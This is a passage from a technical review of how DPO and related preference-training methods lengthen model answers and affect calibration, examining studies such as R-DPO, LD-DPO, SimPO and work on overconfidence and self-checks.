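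Answers can become much longer without a wide gap. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of ending its answer after each token, so its answers average 100 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average length to 200 tokens, but raises the chance of continuing only from 99% to 99.5%. On a pair with a preferred answer of 200 tokens and a rejected answer of 100, this change widens the likelihood gap by 0.5 nats, or a reward margin of 0.05 at β = 0.1. The example is simplified, because a real model's chance of stopping depends partly on what it has already written, but it shows how answers could double in length near the start of training, when the margin is still a small fraction of its final size.

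### A preference for length in the labels

A model can write much longer answers than those in its training data, even when the preferred answers there are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this difference in two datasets labelled by people. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, a difference of 5%. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. Models trained on these pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

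*PIKA* (2025) reports a similar length difference in pairs labelled by a reward model. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, the preferred answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The reward model chose the longest candidate for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. The paper concludes that length wasn't the main influence on the reward model's choices. This is a reasonable conclusion about the labels, but Park and colleagues' results show that a length difference of this size doesn't guarantee a small effect on the trained model.

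β can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, studied what happens when all raters share a liking for some feature of an answer, such as length. If the liking adds c to an answer's score on the Bradley–Terry scale, a fully trained model's odds of writing an answer with the feature, rather than an otherwise equivalent answer without it, rise by a factor of e^(c/β). Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 52.5% of the time, which makes c equal to 0.1. The odds in favour of the longer answer then rise by a factor of 1.2 at β = 0.5, 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 7.4 at β = 0.05.

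When a language model supplies the labels, its bias toward longer answers enters the data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared two ways of labelling the same answers before DPO. In one, GPT-4o chose the preferred answer, and in the other, the larger model's answer was always preferred. On AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on the other set, and according to the paper, GPT-4o's length bias is the likely reason.

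Not all judges prefer longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on solutions to GSM8K's arithmetic problems, including solutions rewritten to be at least two to three times as long. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, chose the correct solution over an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct one was verbose, but only 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, from AllenAI, was 81.2% accurate with concise correct solutions and 56.2% accurate with verbose ones. Using a different labeller could therefore weaken or reverse the length preference in a dataset, at least for arithmetic.

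Correcting for the labels' bias towards longer answers shortens a model's answers without keeping it closer to the reference model. Ferrara and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of about 31,000 judgements by 227 people on 10,461 pairs of answers. Their objective, BA-DPO, learns how much raters favour an answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. It then gives a pair less weight if raters preferred the longer answer and more if they preferred the shorter one. The correction removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused in models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. Judged quality didn't fall, and the models drifted no further from the reference model than under DPO.

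The remaining half may not be a fault, since a longer answer may contain a needed caveat or example. Ferrara and colleagues proved that preference labels alone can't distinguish a general bias towards long answers from a real advantage of long answers, because both explanations give every judgement the same probability. The developer therefore has to decide on other grounds how much of the preference for length to remove.

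### How far DPO's answers outgrow the data

Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on the dialogues and the summaries, using β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model. On average, the answers were much longer than both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Many were far longer than almost anything in the training set, so the models weren't just copying its lengths. Models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers, which agrees with the amplification that Ferrara and colleagues describe.

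To find out why, Park and colleagues compared the implicit reward with answer length. The two had little or no correlation on the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained model wrote itself. They concluded that DPO fails in the same way as reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. In both cases, they argued, the reward is sensible for the kind of answers it was trained on but rises with length on other answers, so the language model learns to write longer ones.

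Summing log-probabilities could produce part of this correlation even if the model had no error to exploit. When a model writes an answer, it tends to pick tokens that it makes more likely than the reference model does. If the difference averages 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer will have a higher implicit reward than a 100-token answer simply because it has more tokens. Answers from the dataset don't have this built-in upward drift. So the correlation is consistent with Park and colleagues' explanation but doesn't establish it.

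### Judges that reward the extra length

Evaluation can hide the problem if the judge scores long answers higher. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 compared 13-billion-parameter models with an older OpenAI model. The models' win rates had a 0.96 correlation with the average number of different tokens in their answers. Better models may also give more information, so the correlation doesn't show that length caused the wins. The experiment by Dubois and colleagues in the first section is stronger evidence because it used instructions to change the length of one model's answers.

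Judge bias may also explain why DPO often seems to finish learning early. In a run on the dialogues at β = 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked at about the same time, while length and drift from the reference model kept increasing. Park and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learned the length that GPT-4 favours and then failed to learn subtler qualities. When they added a length penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs. The final model had a higher win rate than the ordinary DPO model, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

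A judge's bias toward longer answers can also affect how methods rank. With Mistral-Instruct, CPO narrowly beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, which had no length correction at the time. CPO's answers there averaged 812 tokens, and SimPO's averaged 539. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's win rate fell from 28.8% to 23.8% after length correction. Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favour longer answers.

### Charging for extra tokens

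Park and colleagues' remedy, usually called R-DPO, charges each answer α points of reward per token. They derived it by subtracting this charge from the score in reinforcement learning and repeating the steps that lead to DPO. The result is

loss = −log σ(reward margin + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected))

With α = 0.01, an answer needs one extra point of reward to offset every 100 tokens it adds. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term adds 1 inside σ, so the gradient's weight at the start of training is 0.27 instead of DPO's 0.5. The weight is 0.73 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter. The length term works like SimPO's target margin, except that its size and sign depend on the difference in length. Training pushes for a wider gap when the preferred answer is shorter and a narrower one when it is longer. Widening the gap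 can therefore make answers shorter if it happens on pairs whose preferred answer is the shorter one.

At the same β, the penalty shortened answers considerably. Win rates rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's headline gain of up to 20% comes from comparing models with different β. Penalised models trained with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models trained with β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries.

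This comparison shows the benefit of controlling length with a penalty rather than a large β. A large β keeps answers short by holding the whole model close to the reference model, which also limits useful changes. A length penalty lets the model change in other ways. Since β differs between the two groups, the gain doesn't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

The experiments used one model size and two datasets of short texts. When Meng and colleagues tested newer models on AlpacaEval 2, R-DPO's answers were only 1 to 10% shorter than DPO's, and R-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate in three of four setups.

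### Discounting the tail of the longer answer

LD-DPO reduces the influence of the extra tokens in longer answers instead of penalizing them. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute DPO's sensitivity to length to how its loss changes with each answer's probability. The less likely an answer is, the more a given change in its probability affects the loss, and long answers are usually much less likely than short ones.

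If the preferred answer is longer, they argue, training mainly makes it more likely, so the model learns to write longer answers. If the rejected answer is longer, training mainly makes it less likely, which doesn't necessarily make the shorter preferred answer more likely and so would do little to shorten the model's output.

One step in this account is doubtful, because training changes the model's weights, not the probabilities directly. A change in the weights alters an unlikely answer's probability by a proportionally smaller amount, which cancels the larger effect that a change in that probability has on the loss. The DPO loss is equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities, as the formula in the first section shows. A longer answer still has more influence, but because its log-probability is a sum over more tokens.

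The remedy doesn't depend on that step. If the shorter answer in a pair has m tokens, LD-DPO scores the longer one as

log-probability of the first m tokens + α × log-probability of the rest

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting α = 0 ignores the longer answer's tokens beyond the length of the shorter one. If a 500-token preferred answer gains 0.02 nats per token and the rejected answer has 100 tokens, the gain counts as 10 nats under DPO, 6 nats with α = 0.5 and 2 nats with α = 0.

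Liu and colleagues tested LD-DPO on six models trained with UltraFeedback. The table shows the models' average answer length in tokens on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 220 | 266 | 246 | 208 |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 471 | 449 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 167 | 235 | 194 | 144 |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 374 | 308 |
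| Qwen2-7B, base | 173 | 204 | 181 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 430 | 356 |

DPO lengthened the answers of all six models by 8 to 41%. On MT-Bench, it lengthened the answers of all but Qwen2-7B-Instruct, whose answers became 11% shorter. LD-DPO's answers were 8 to 39% shorter than DPO's according to the table, or 10 to 40% according to the abstract. They were even shorter than the models' answers before preference training, yet LD-DPO's length-controlled win rates were 1.9 to 5.3 points higher than DPO's. Preference training can therefore improve answers without lengthening them.

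The size of LD-DPO's lead is less certain, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α but kept DPO's β at 0.1, and the best α varied between models. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, answers became much shorter as α fell from 1 to 0.5 and only slightly shorter below that. Quality peaked at 0.5, which suggests that the tail of a long answer contains some information about what people prefer.

Another test on the same model casts doubt on long preferred answers as the main cause of verbosity. Discounting the tails of preferred answers alone cut the average output from 393 to 352 tokens, discounting the tails of rejected answers alone cut it to 351, and discounting both cut it to 308. If long preferred answers were the main cause, discounting their tails should have shortened the output more than discounting the tails of rejected answers did.

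### What a per-token average does and doesn't fix

SimPO's reward is an average over tokens, so a gain of 0.02 nats per token counts the same in an answer of 100 tokens as in one of 500. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with a version that used sums. On UltraFeedback pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter, the version with sums still gave the rejected answer the higher reward. Averaging fixed this problem, and SimPO ranked the preferred answer higher whatever the difference in length.

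The effect on the length of new answers was less consistent. On AlpacaEval 2, averaging cut Mistral-Base's answers from 2,345 to 1,868 characters, or 20%, but lengthened Mistral-Instruct's from 2,067 to 2,193. On Arena-Hard, it shortened both models' answers, by 18% and 21%.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes DPO's verbosity to preferred answers being longer and presents SimPO's length averaging as a direct remedy. The average answer lengths, in characters, that Meng and colleagues measured on AlpacaEval 2 don't support a claim that strong.

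| Set-up | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,380 | 1,868 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,024 | 2,193 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,856 | 1,795 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,983 | 1,825 |

SimPO's answers were 13 to 26% longer than DPO's in three set-ups and 3% shorter in the fourth. Meng and colleagues nevertheless argue that SimPO exploits length very little, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its plain one. This is true in three of the four set-ups, but on Mistral-Instruct the length-controlled win rate was 32.1% and the plain one 34.8%, so some of SimPO's success there depended on length.

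SimPO's averaging removes the extra weight that summing gives to long answers, but it doesn't change which answers the raters preferred. If those answers usually contain more examples and longer lists, SimPO still trains the model to write that way.

Differences in length bias may explain why averaging helps DPO on some datasets and hurts it on others. When Meng and colleagues replaced the sums in DPO with averages, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% on Mistral-Base but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% on Mistral-Instruct. They note that preferred answers were much longer than rejected ones in the training data for Mistral-Base, but about the same length in the data for Mistral-Instruct. Averaging therefore had little length bias to remove from Mistral-Instruct, and may only have reduced the influence of long answers that were worth learning from.

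### Does the gap itself predict length?

The main evidence that wider gaps make answers longer comes from Park and colleagues' experiments, in which models trained with a smaller β, which lets the likelihood gap grow further, wrote longer answers. But β also controls how strongly training amplifies raters' preference for length and how far the model drifts from the reference model. When training included a length penalty, models with a small β wrote answers as short as those of models trained without the penalty at β = 0.5, even though they drifted significantly further. Overall, Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and KL divergence, which measures this drift.

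Comparisons between objectives don't show a clear link either. IPO has a finite target for the gap and DPO has none, yet IPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of Meng and colleagues' four set-ups. This is only indirect evidence, because they tuned IPO over a range that includes a target of 50 nats and didn't report the gap IPO reached.

The ratio γ/β, the lead at which SimPO's push falls to half its maximum, doesn't explain the differences in length any better. It was 0.8 nats per token for Mistral-Base and 0.12 for Mistral-Instruct, but SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's by similar amounts, 26% and 21%. For Llama-3-Instruct it was 0.56, between the other two, but SimPO's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's.

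Results can differ even when β and γ are the same. Meng and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 3 8B using SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1, as did Liu and colleagues. SimPO's answers were 13% longer than DPO's in Meng's study and 17% shorter in Liu's. The studies used different batch sizes, learning rates and searches for DPO's best settings, any of which could have affected the comparison.

Training data more plausibly explains much of the variation. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the answers, and DPO lengthened its output by 21%. Meng and colleagues trained the same model on pairs of its own answers, and DPO shortened its output by 2%. The two studies also used different training settings, so the comparison is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

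#### A test that found no correlation

Shi and colleagues tested whether the average log-probability per token that a model gave to preferred validation answers correlated with the average number of tokens in its new answers. Across saved versions of their two Cohere models, the correlation was not statistically significant for either the 7B model (−0.114, p = 0.266) or the 35B model (0.198, p = 0.173).

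The test isn't sensitive enough to rule out a moderate link. The reported figures imply about 97 saved versions of the 7B model and 49 of the 35B model. With 49 independent versions, a true correlation as high as 0.45 would be consistent with the result. Versions from the same training run resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. The analysis also pools DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, so a link within one objective could disappear in the combined data.

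Shi and colleagues tested the preferred answer's likelihood. They also recorded the gap during training but didn't report whether it correlated with length. The preferred answer's likelihood can't stand in for the gap because it can fall while the gap widens, an effect called likelihood displacement.

The likelihoods a model assigns to existing answers can also be a misleading guide to the length of its own. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between length and average log-probability on held-out answers and found 0.82 for SimPO with sums, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with averages. DPO thus favoured long existing answers more strongly than SimPO with averages did, but its own answers were generally no longer and often shorter.

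None of these studies plots answer length against the gap a model reached. Meng and colleagues tracked win rate and ranking accuracy, but not length, as they raised γ. The 2025 and 2026 experiments described here change the labels or correct for length, but don't vary the gap separately. A direct test would raise γ on pairs whose preferred and rejected answers are the same length, then measure the length of the model's answers.

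## Does preference training leave models overconfident?

Chat models tend to be more confident than their accuracy justifies, and much of the problem comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat model. How much preference training contributes is less clear. In the most closely controlled comparison, DPO reduced the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but made its confidence a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Other experiments give different results, partly because researchers use "confidence" to mean three different things.

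### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose a user asks who won the 1930 Nobel Prize in Literature and a model answers "Sinclair Lewis". The answer probability is the probability the model gives to that text. The self-check probability is the probability that it replies "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether its answer is correct. Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is when asked, either as a number or in words such as "somewhat high".

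The answer probability suits multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer. On open questions, a model can word the same answer in many ways, and the probability is split among them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sample 50 answers to each question and group those that mean the same thing. They take the largest group's share as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers name Lewis, the confidence is 70%.

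DPO directly changes the probabilities of the answers in its training pairs. It can change the self-check and stated confidence only indirectly, unless the pairs include self-checks or statements of confidence.

All three kinds of confidence are less accurate in chat models than in the base models they came from, which have only learnt to predict text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The table shows the average ECE across the six models.

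| Kind of confidence | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Self-check probability | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated as a percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words | 0.34 | 0.50 |

These figures cover all four options for each question, so they aren't comparable with an ECE that covers only the answers a model chose. A model that gave every option 80% confidence would have an ECE of 0.55, because only a quarter of the options are right. The chat models made this kind of mistake when the researchers presented each option as the model's own answer. Their confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked.

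Reports of this pattern go back at least to 2022. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) and Tian and colleagues (2023) all found that post-training, the training that follows text prediction, made calibration worse. Tian and colleagues also found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. The table shows the opposite for newer models, but the test puts stated confidence at a disadvantage because the four separately stated confidences need not add up to 100%.

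Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the chat models without the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, to test whether the chat format itself worsened calibration. Post-training alone raised the ECE of the answer probability by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and another 1.1 with the chat format. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of the imitation training that usually comes before it in post-training. The paper cites earlier work that attributed poor calibration mainly to imitation training and machine-written training data.

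### Confidence in the model's own answers

Chat models give an answer higher confidence when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. On MMLU, confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 percentage points for the self-check, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for confidence expressed in words. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

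This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. This would be partly reasonable in ordinary use, because a model is more likely to give answers it rates as probable. But in the MMLU test, the researchers attributed each of the four options to the model in turn, so the attribution gave no information about which was right.

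The bias also appeared on open questions, including GSM8K's arithmetic problems, where the self-check was 20 points higher for the model's own answers. Some of the overconfidence researchers measure in chat models therefore depends on how they ask about it. The experiment compares two ways of presenting an answer to a finished model, so it doesn't show which stage of training produced the bias.

### Three ways of training the same model

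Xie and colleagues, whose DPO results appear in the first section, also trained the same model with two other methods. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers. The other was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the more successful ones more likely. All three runs started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, used data from seven tasks, and lasted 1,600 steps.

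Four of the tasks have a fixed set of labels, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. For these, confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. The other three tasks are GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA (general knowledge questions), one with supporting documents and one without. For these, confidence was the self-check probability. The table shows averages over all seven tasks.

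| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper's abstract concludes that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Compared with the starting model, however, only DPO's AUROC got worse. GRPO slightly improved both AUROC and calibration error (ECE), and DPO reduced ECE on all seven tasks. Both methods did much worse than supervised fine-tuning.

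The starting model was also a poor baseline for testing whether preference training causes overconfidence, because its developers had already trained it with GRPO and it was already overconfident. On the four tasks with fixed labels, its average confidence was about 98.5% and its accuracy was 82.0%. DPO raised confidence to 99.4% and accuracy to 87.5%, so the gap between them fell from about 16.5 points to about 12.

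#### Where DPO weakened the ranking of errors

DPO's lower average AUROC comes almost entirely from its sharp fall on GSM8K. The average over the other six tasks hardly changed, because a loss on yes/no reading questions roughly offset a gain on sentence completion. The GSM8K drop is too large to be sampling error on the 1,319 test questions, but it is limited to one task, with one reported result for each method.

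Xie and colleagues sorted the starting model's GSM8K answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. Average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the groups, but accuracy still rose across those nine, from 84% in the least confident to almost 99% in the most confident. Differences in confidence too small to show in three decimal places still helped predict which answers were wrong. After DPO, average confidence again rounded to 1.000 in nine groups, but their accuracy stayed between 93% and 98% with no steady rise.

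#### Too certain in both directions

On TriviaQA without documents, DPO left the model too certain that some answers were right and that others were wrong. The table compares some of the ten groups after DPO and after supervised fine-tuning.

| Group, by confidence | DPO: confidence | DPO: accuracy | Supervised: confidence | Supervised: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.00 | 14% | 0.12 | 5% |
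| Fourth | 0.00 | 27% | 0.31 | 23% |
| Fifth | 0.29 | 42% | 0.46 | 44% |
| Sixth | 1.00 | 62% | 0.64 | 64% |
| Seventh | 1.00 | 88% | 0.78 | 81% |
| Highest tenth | 1.00 | 88% | 0.94 | 98% |

The starting model's average confidence was 18 points too high. After DPO, average confidence over all ten groups was 53%, the same as the accuracy. The ECE was still 0.172, because the model's confidence was close to 0 or 1 for almost every answer.

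Such extreme values are hard to use. In another test, Xie and colleagues let a model look up documents only when its self-check probability fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookups from just 25% to 31% of questions, because few answers had a confidence between those values. With the supervised model, the same change increased lookups from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model checked its answers. Xie and colleagues didn't run this test on the DPO model, but its confidence on TriviaQA was at least as polarised as the starting model's.

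### Why imitation training favours calibration

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to what each loss rewards. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct text. If we score each answer only as right or wrong, a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets 60% of them right has an average loss of 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training pushes confidence towards accuracy.

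Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its confidence, such as lowering every 70% to 60%, would reduce its cross-entropy. They also claim that ordinary training finds and makes these adjustments, but this is partly an assumption. It holds only if the model can roughly predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

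Their more than 650 experiments support this account. Base models were almost always well calibrated when they answered immediately. When they reasoned step by step, they became underconfident on mathematics because they couldn't predict the answer their reasoning would produce. Chat models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, although Xie and colleagues found that self-check probabilities exceeded accuracy on the same problems. Whether a model counts as overconfident can therefore depend on which kind of confidence researchers measure.

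#### Does DPO's loss favour overconfidence?

DPO's loss has no comparable term that matches confidence to accuracy. Xie and colleagues argue that a model has to become overconfident in its preferred outputs to rank preferences accurately, but this doesn't follow for long answers, because likelihood displacement can make the preferred answer less likely while the gap between it and the rejected answer widens. Nakkiran and colleagues have no reason to expect calibration after DPO, but say that their theory doesn't rule it out.

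The argument is stronger for the self-check, which has only two possible replies. If the preferred reply is "Yes", the self-check probability is σ(likelihood gap), so the gap completely determines the confidence. Suppose a share s of a model's answers to some group of questions is correct, and the model can't tell which ones. Among the self-check pairs for this group, "Yes" is the preferred reply in a share s and "No" in the rest. Supervised fine-tuning then settles on a probability of s for "Yes". DPO settles on a reward margin of ln(s/(1 − s)), as explained earlier, which means that

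log-odds of "Yes" = log-odds under the reference model + ln(s/(1 − s)) / β

With β = 1 and a reference model at even odds, this gives a probability of exactly s. But Xie and colleagues used β = 0.05, which multiplies the second term by 20. If 70% of the answers are correct, reaching the margin of 0.85 requires the log-odds to change by 17 nats, and the odds of "Yes" become about 23 million to one. The probability of "Yes" is 98% if 55% of the answers are correct, and 2% if 45% are.

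Fully trained DPO would therefore make the self-check behave almost like a switch that flips where half the answers are correct. The TriviaQA results look much like this. After DPO, confidence jumped from 0.29 to 1.00 between groups that were 42% and 62% accurate. The starting model's confidence jumped between groups that were 24% and 34% accurate. DPO moved the jump to a more sensible place, near 50% accuracy, but did not make it less abrupt.

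This mechanism depends on training pairs that contain the self-check, as Xie and colleagues' pairs did. Ordinary preference data consists of chat answers, so DPO on it wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

#### How far the comparison extends

The supervised model's excellent ECE partly reflects its training, which included correct and incorrect solutions with the same yes/no question that the researchers later used to measure its confidence. Its results show that targeted training can calibrate the self-check, but not that imitation training on ordinary chat data would do so. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues also predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data.

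The rejected answers also differed from those in ordinary preference data, where both answers usually have some merit. Xie and colleagues chose a wrong label at random for the tasks with fixed labels and for the self-check, and used an empty string for GSM8K and TriviaQA answers. Training a model to prefer a solution to an empty string teaches it nothing about the difference between good and bad reasoning.

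The methods also processed different amounts of training data. In 1,600 steps, supervised fine-tuning went through 51,200 examples, while DPO went through 25,600 pairs at half the learning rate. These differences probably don't explain a gap as large as 0.034 versus 0.117 in ECE, but they make its exact size hard to interpret.

### Do models flag fewer of their own errors?

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, used more realistic pairs and found that models caught fewer of their own mistakes after DPO. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 2,000 GSM8K training problems. One version of the model was trained to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones that a model had written. The other was trained to prefer accurate "PASS" or "FAIL" verdicts on a proposed answer to inaccurate ones. Both used DPO with β = 0.1 for one pass through the data, about 119 steps.

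Each model then solved test problems and checked its own answers in writing.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| Trained on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| Trained on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

The middle column is based on few wrong answers. The original model flagged 40 of its 59 wrong answers, the model trained on solutions flagged 21 of 47, and the model trained on verdicts flagged 19 of 41. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce drops this large, but repeating the experiment could give quite different numbers.

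The errors also differ between models. As a model improves, it may correct its obvious mistakes first and leave those that are harder to notice. However, this can't explain the whole fall for the model trained on solutions, which made 12 fewer errors than the original model. Even if the original model had flagged all 12 of those errors, it would also have flagged 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%.

Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training made the models more confident in their outputs. The table's last column supports this, since both trained models also flagged fewer correct answers. But a model can approve answers more readily without getting worse at telling right from wrong. The statistic d′ measures how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily it approves them. From the table's figures, d′ is about 1.6 for the original model, 1.1 after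 training on solutions and 1.6 after training on verdicts.

By this measure, training on verdicts made the model less likely to flag answers as wrong, but no worse at recognising errors. Of the answers it flagged, 68% were wrong, compared with 51% for the original model. Training on solutions may have weakened the model's ability to recognise errors, although with so few errors the difference in d′ could be due to chance. Either change matters to a user who relies on the model to catch mistakes, because more than half of the errors now go unflagged.

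### A preference for confident answers

Overconfidence could also come from the preferences themselves. If raters reward answers that sound sure, a model will learn to sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for this bias in the reward model ArmoRM and in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, whose implicit reward can also rank answers. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark, and added a confidence score to each answer. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3.

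When the two answers in a pair differed only in this line, both models consistently favoured the one with the high score, whether the benchmark labels the answer as preferred or rejected. When the preferred answer had a low score and the rejected one a high score, the models chose the rejected answer far more often than without the scores.

A well-designed reward could sensibly favour the more confident version of a good answer, but it would favour the less confident version of a poor one. The results on rejected answers are therefore the clearer sign of a fault. They aren't conclusive about accuracy, though, because a rejected chat answer may be less helpful without being false.

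A line such as "Confidence: 9" is rare in ordinary preference data, and a model that favours it in the experiment may not favour confident wording in general. Leng and colleagues also tested models rather than people, so the results don't show that human raters have the same bias.

If raters did share such a bias, DPO could amplify it greatly. For example, if they chose the more confidently worded of two equally good answers 55% of the time, full training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of confident wording by 7.4, according to the formula that Ferrara and colleagues derived for shared biases such as a preference for longer answers. A model that had used confident wording half the time would then use it 88% of the time, whether or not its answers were correct.

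DPO can encourage or discourage stated overconfidence, depending on which answers the data label as preferred. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), for example, describes training pairs whose answers differ only in the confidence stated for each claim. The preferred answer states lower confidence in the false claims and higher confidence in the true ones, and the model learns from these pairs with ordinary DPO.

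#### Was the model overconfident already?

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. They had the models answer questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained with DPO or with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, gave mostly high ratings, while the versions with only supervised fine-tuning used a wider range.

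This didn't reliably raise calibration error. The paper reports the ECE of a 7B Mistral model's stated confidence before and after DPO on six datasets, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. ECE rose in six of the 12 comparisons and fell in the other six. On average, it went from 0.369 to 0.362, and AUROC stayed at 0.56, not much better than guessing.

The model had little room to become more overconfident. Before DPO, it got only 9% of GSM8K problems right when it answered without showing its reasoning, yet its ECE of 0.86 implies an average stated confidence of about 95%. Imitation training had either caused this overconfidence or failed to correct it.

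The PPO results don't match the paper's summary, which says that PPO made calibration worse. For Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in nine of 12 comparisons. The largest fall, from 0.437 to 0.257, was on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, where accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while stated confidence stayed close to 100%. As in the results of Xie and colleagues, ECE fell here because the model got better at the task, not because it became less confident.

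### What can DPO be blamed for?

DPO seems to damage calibration most when the starting model is well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They measured calibration by grouping sampled answers by meaning, and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated. This comparison comes closer than the others to isolating DPO's effect on a model that reinforcement learning hadn't already changed, but it covers only one model family.

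Other studies show how badly calibrated some models are, but they show less about why. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.378 after DPO and 0.390 after SimPO on 22,267 factual questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, call overconfidence the predominant calibration failure in preference-trained models. But they chose four models for their notably poor calibration, three of them trained with DPO, so their sample can't show how common the problem is.

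Not every chat model is badly calibrated. Xie and colleagues tested five open models without further training and found average ECEs ranging from 0.111 for GLM-4-9B to 0.256 for Gemma-3-4B. GLM-4-9B's ECE was below 0.03 on two of the multiple-choice tasks.

These experiments support the claim that DPO can make a model's confidence more extreme and its self-checks more lenient. They don't show that a wider preference margin causes this, because none varies the margin while holding the data and training time fixed. Nikazad and Ramanujan observed that reward margins grew throughout training and the trained models flagged fewer errors, but they measured flagging only before and after training. The growing margin could have caused the drop in flagging, or training on answers labelled correct could have caused both.

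## Is the width of the gap itself what causes the overconfidence?

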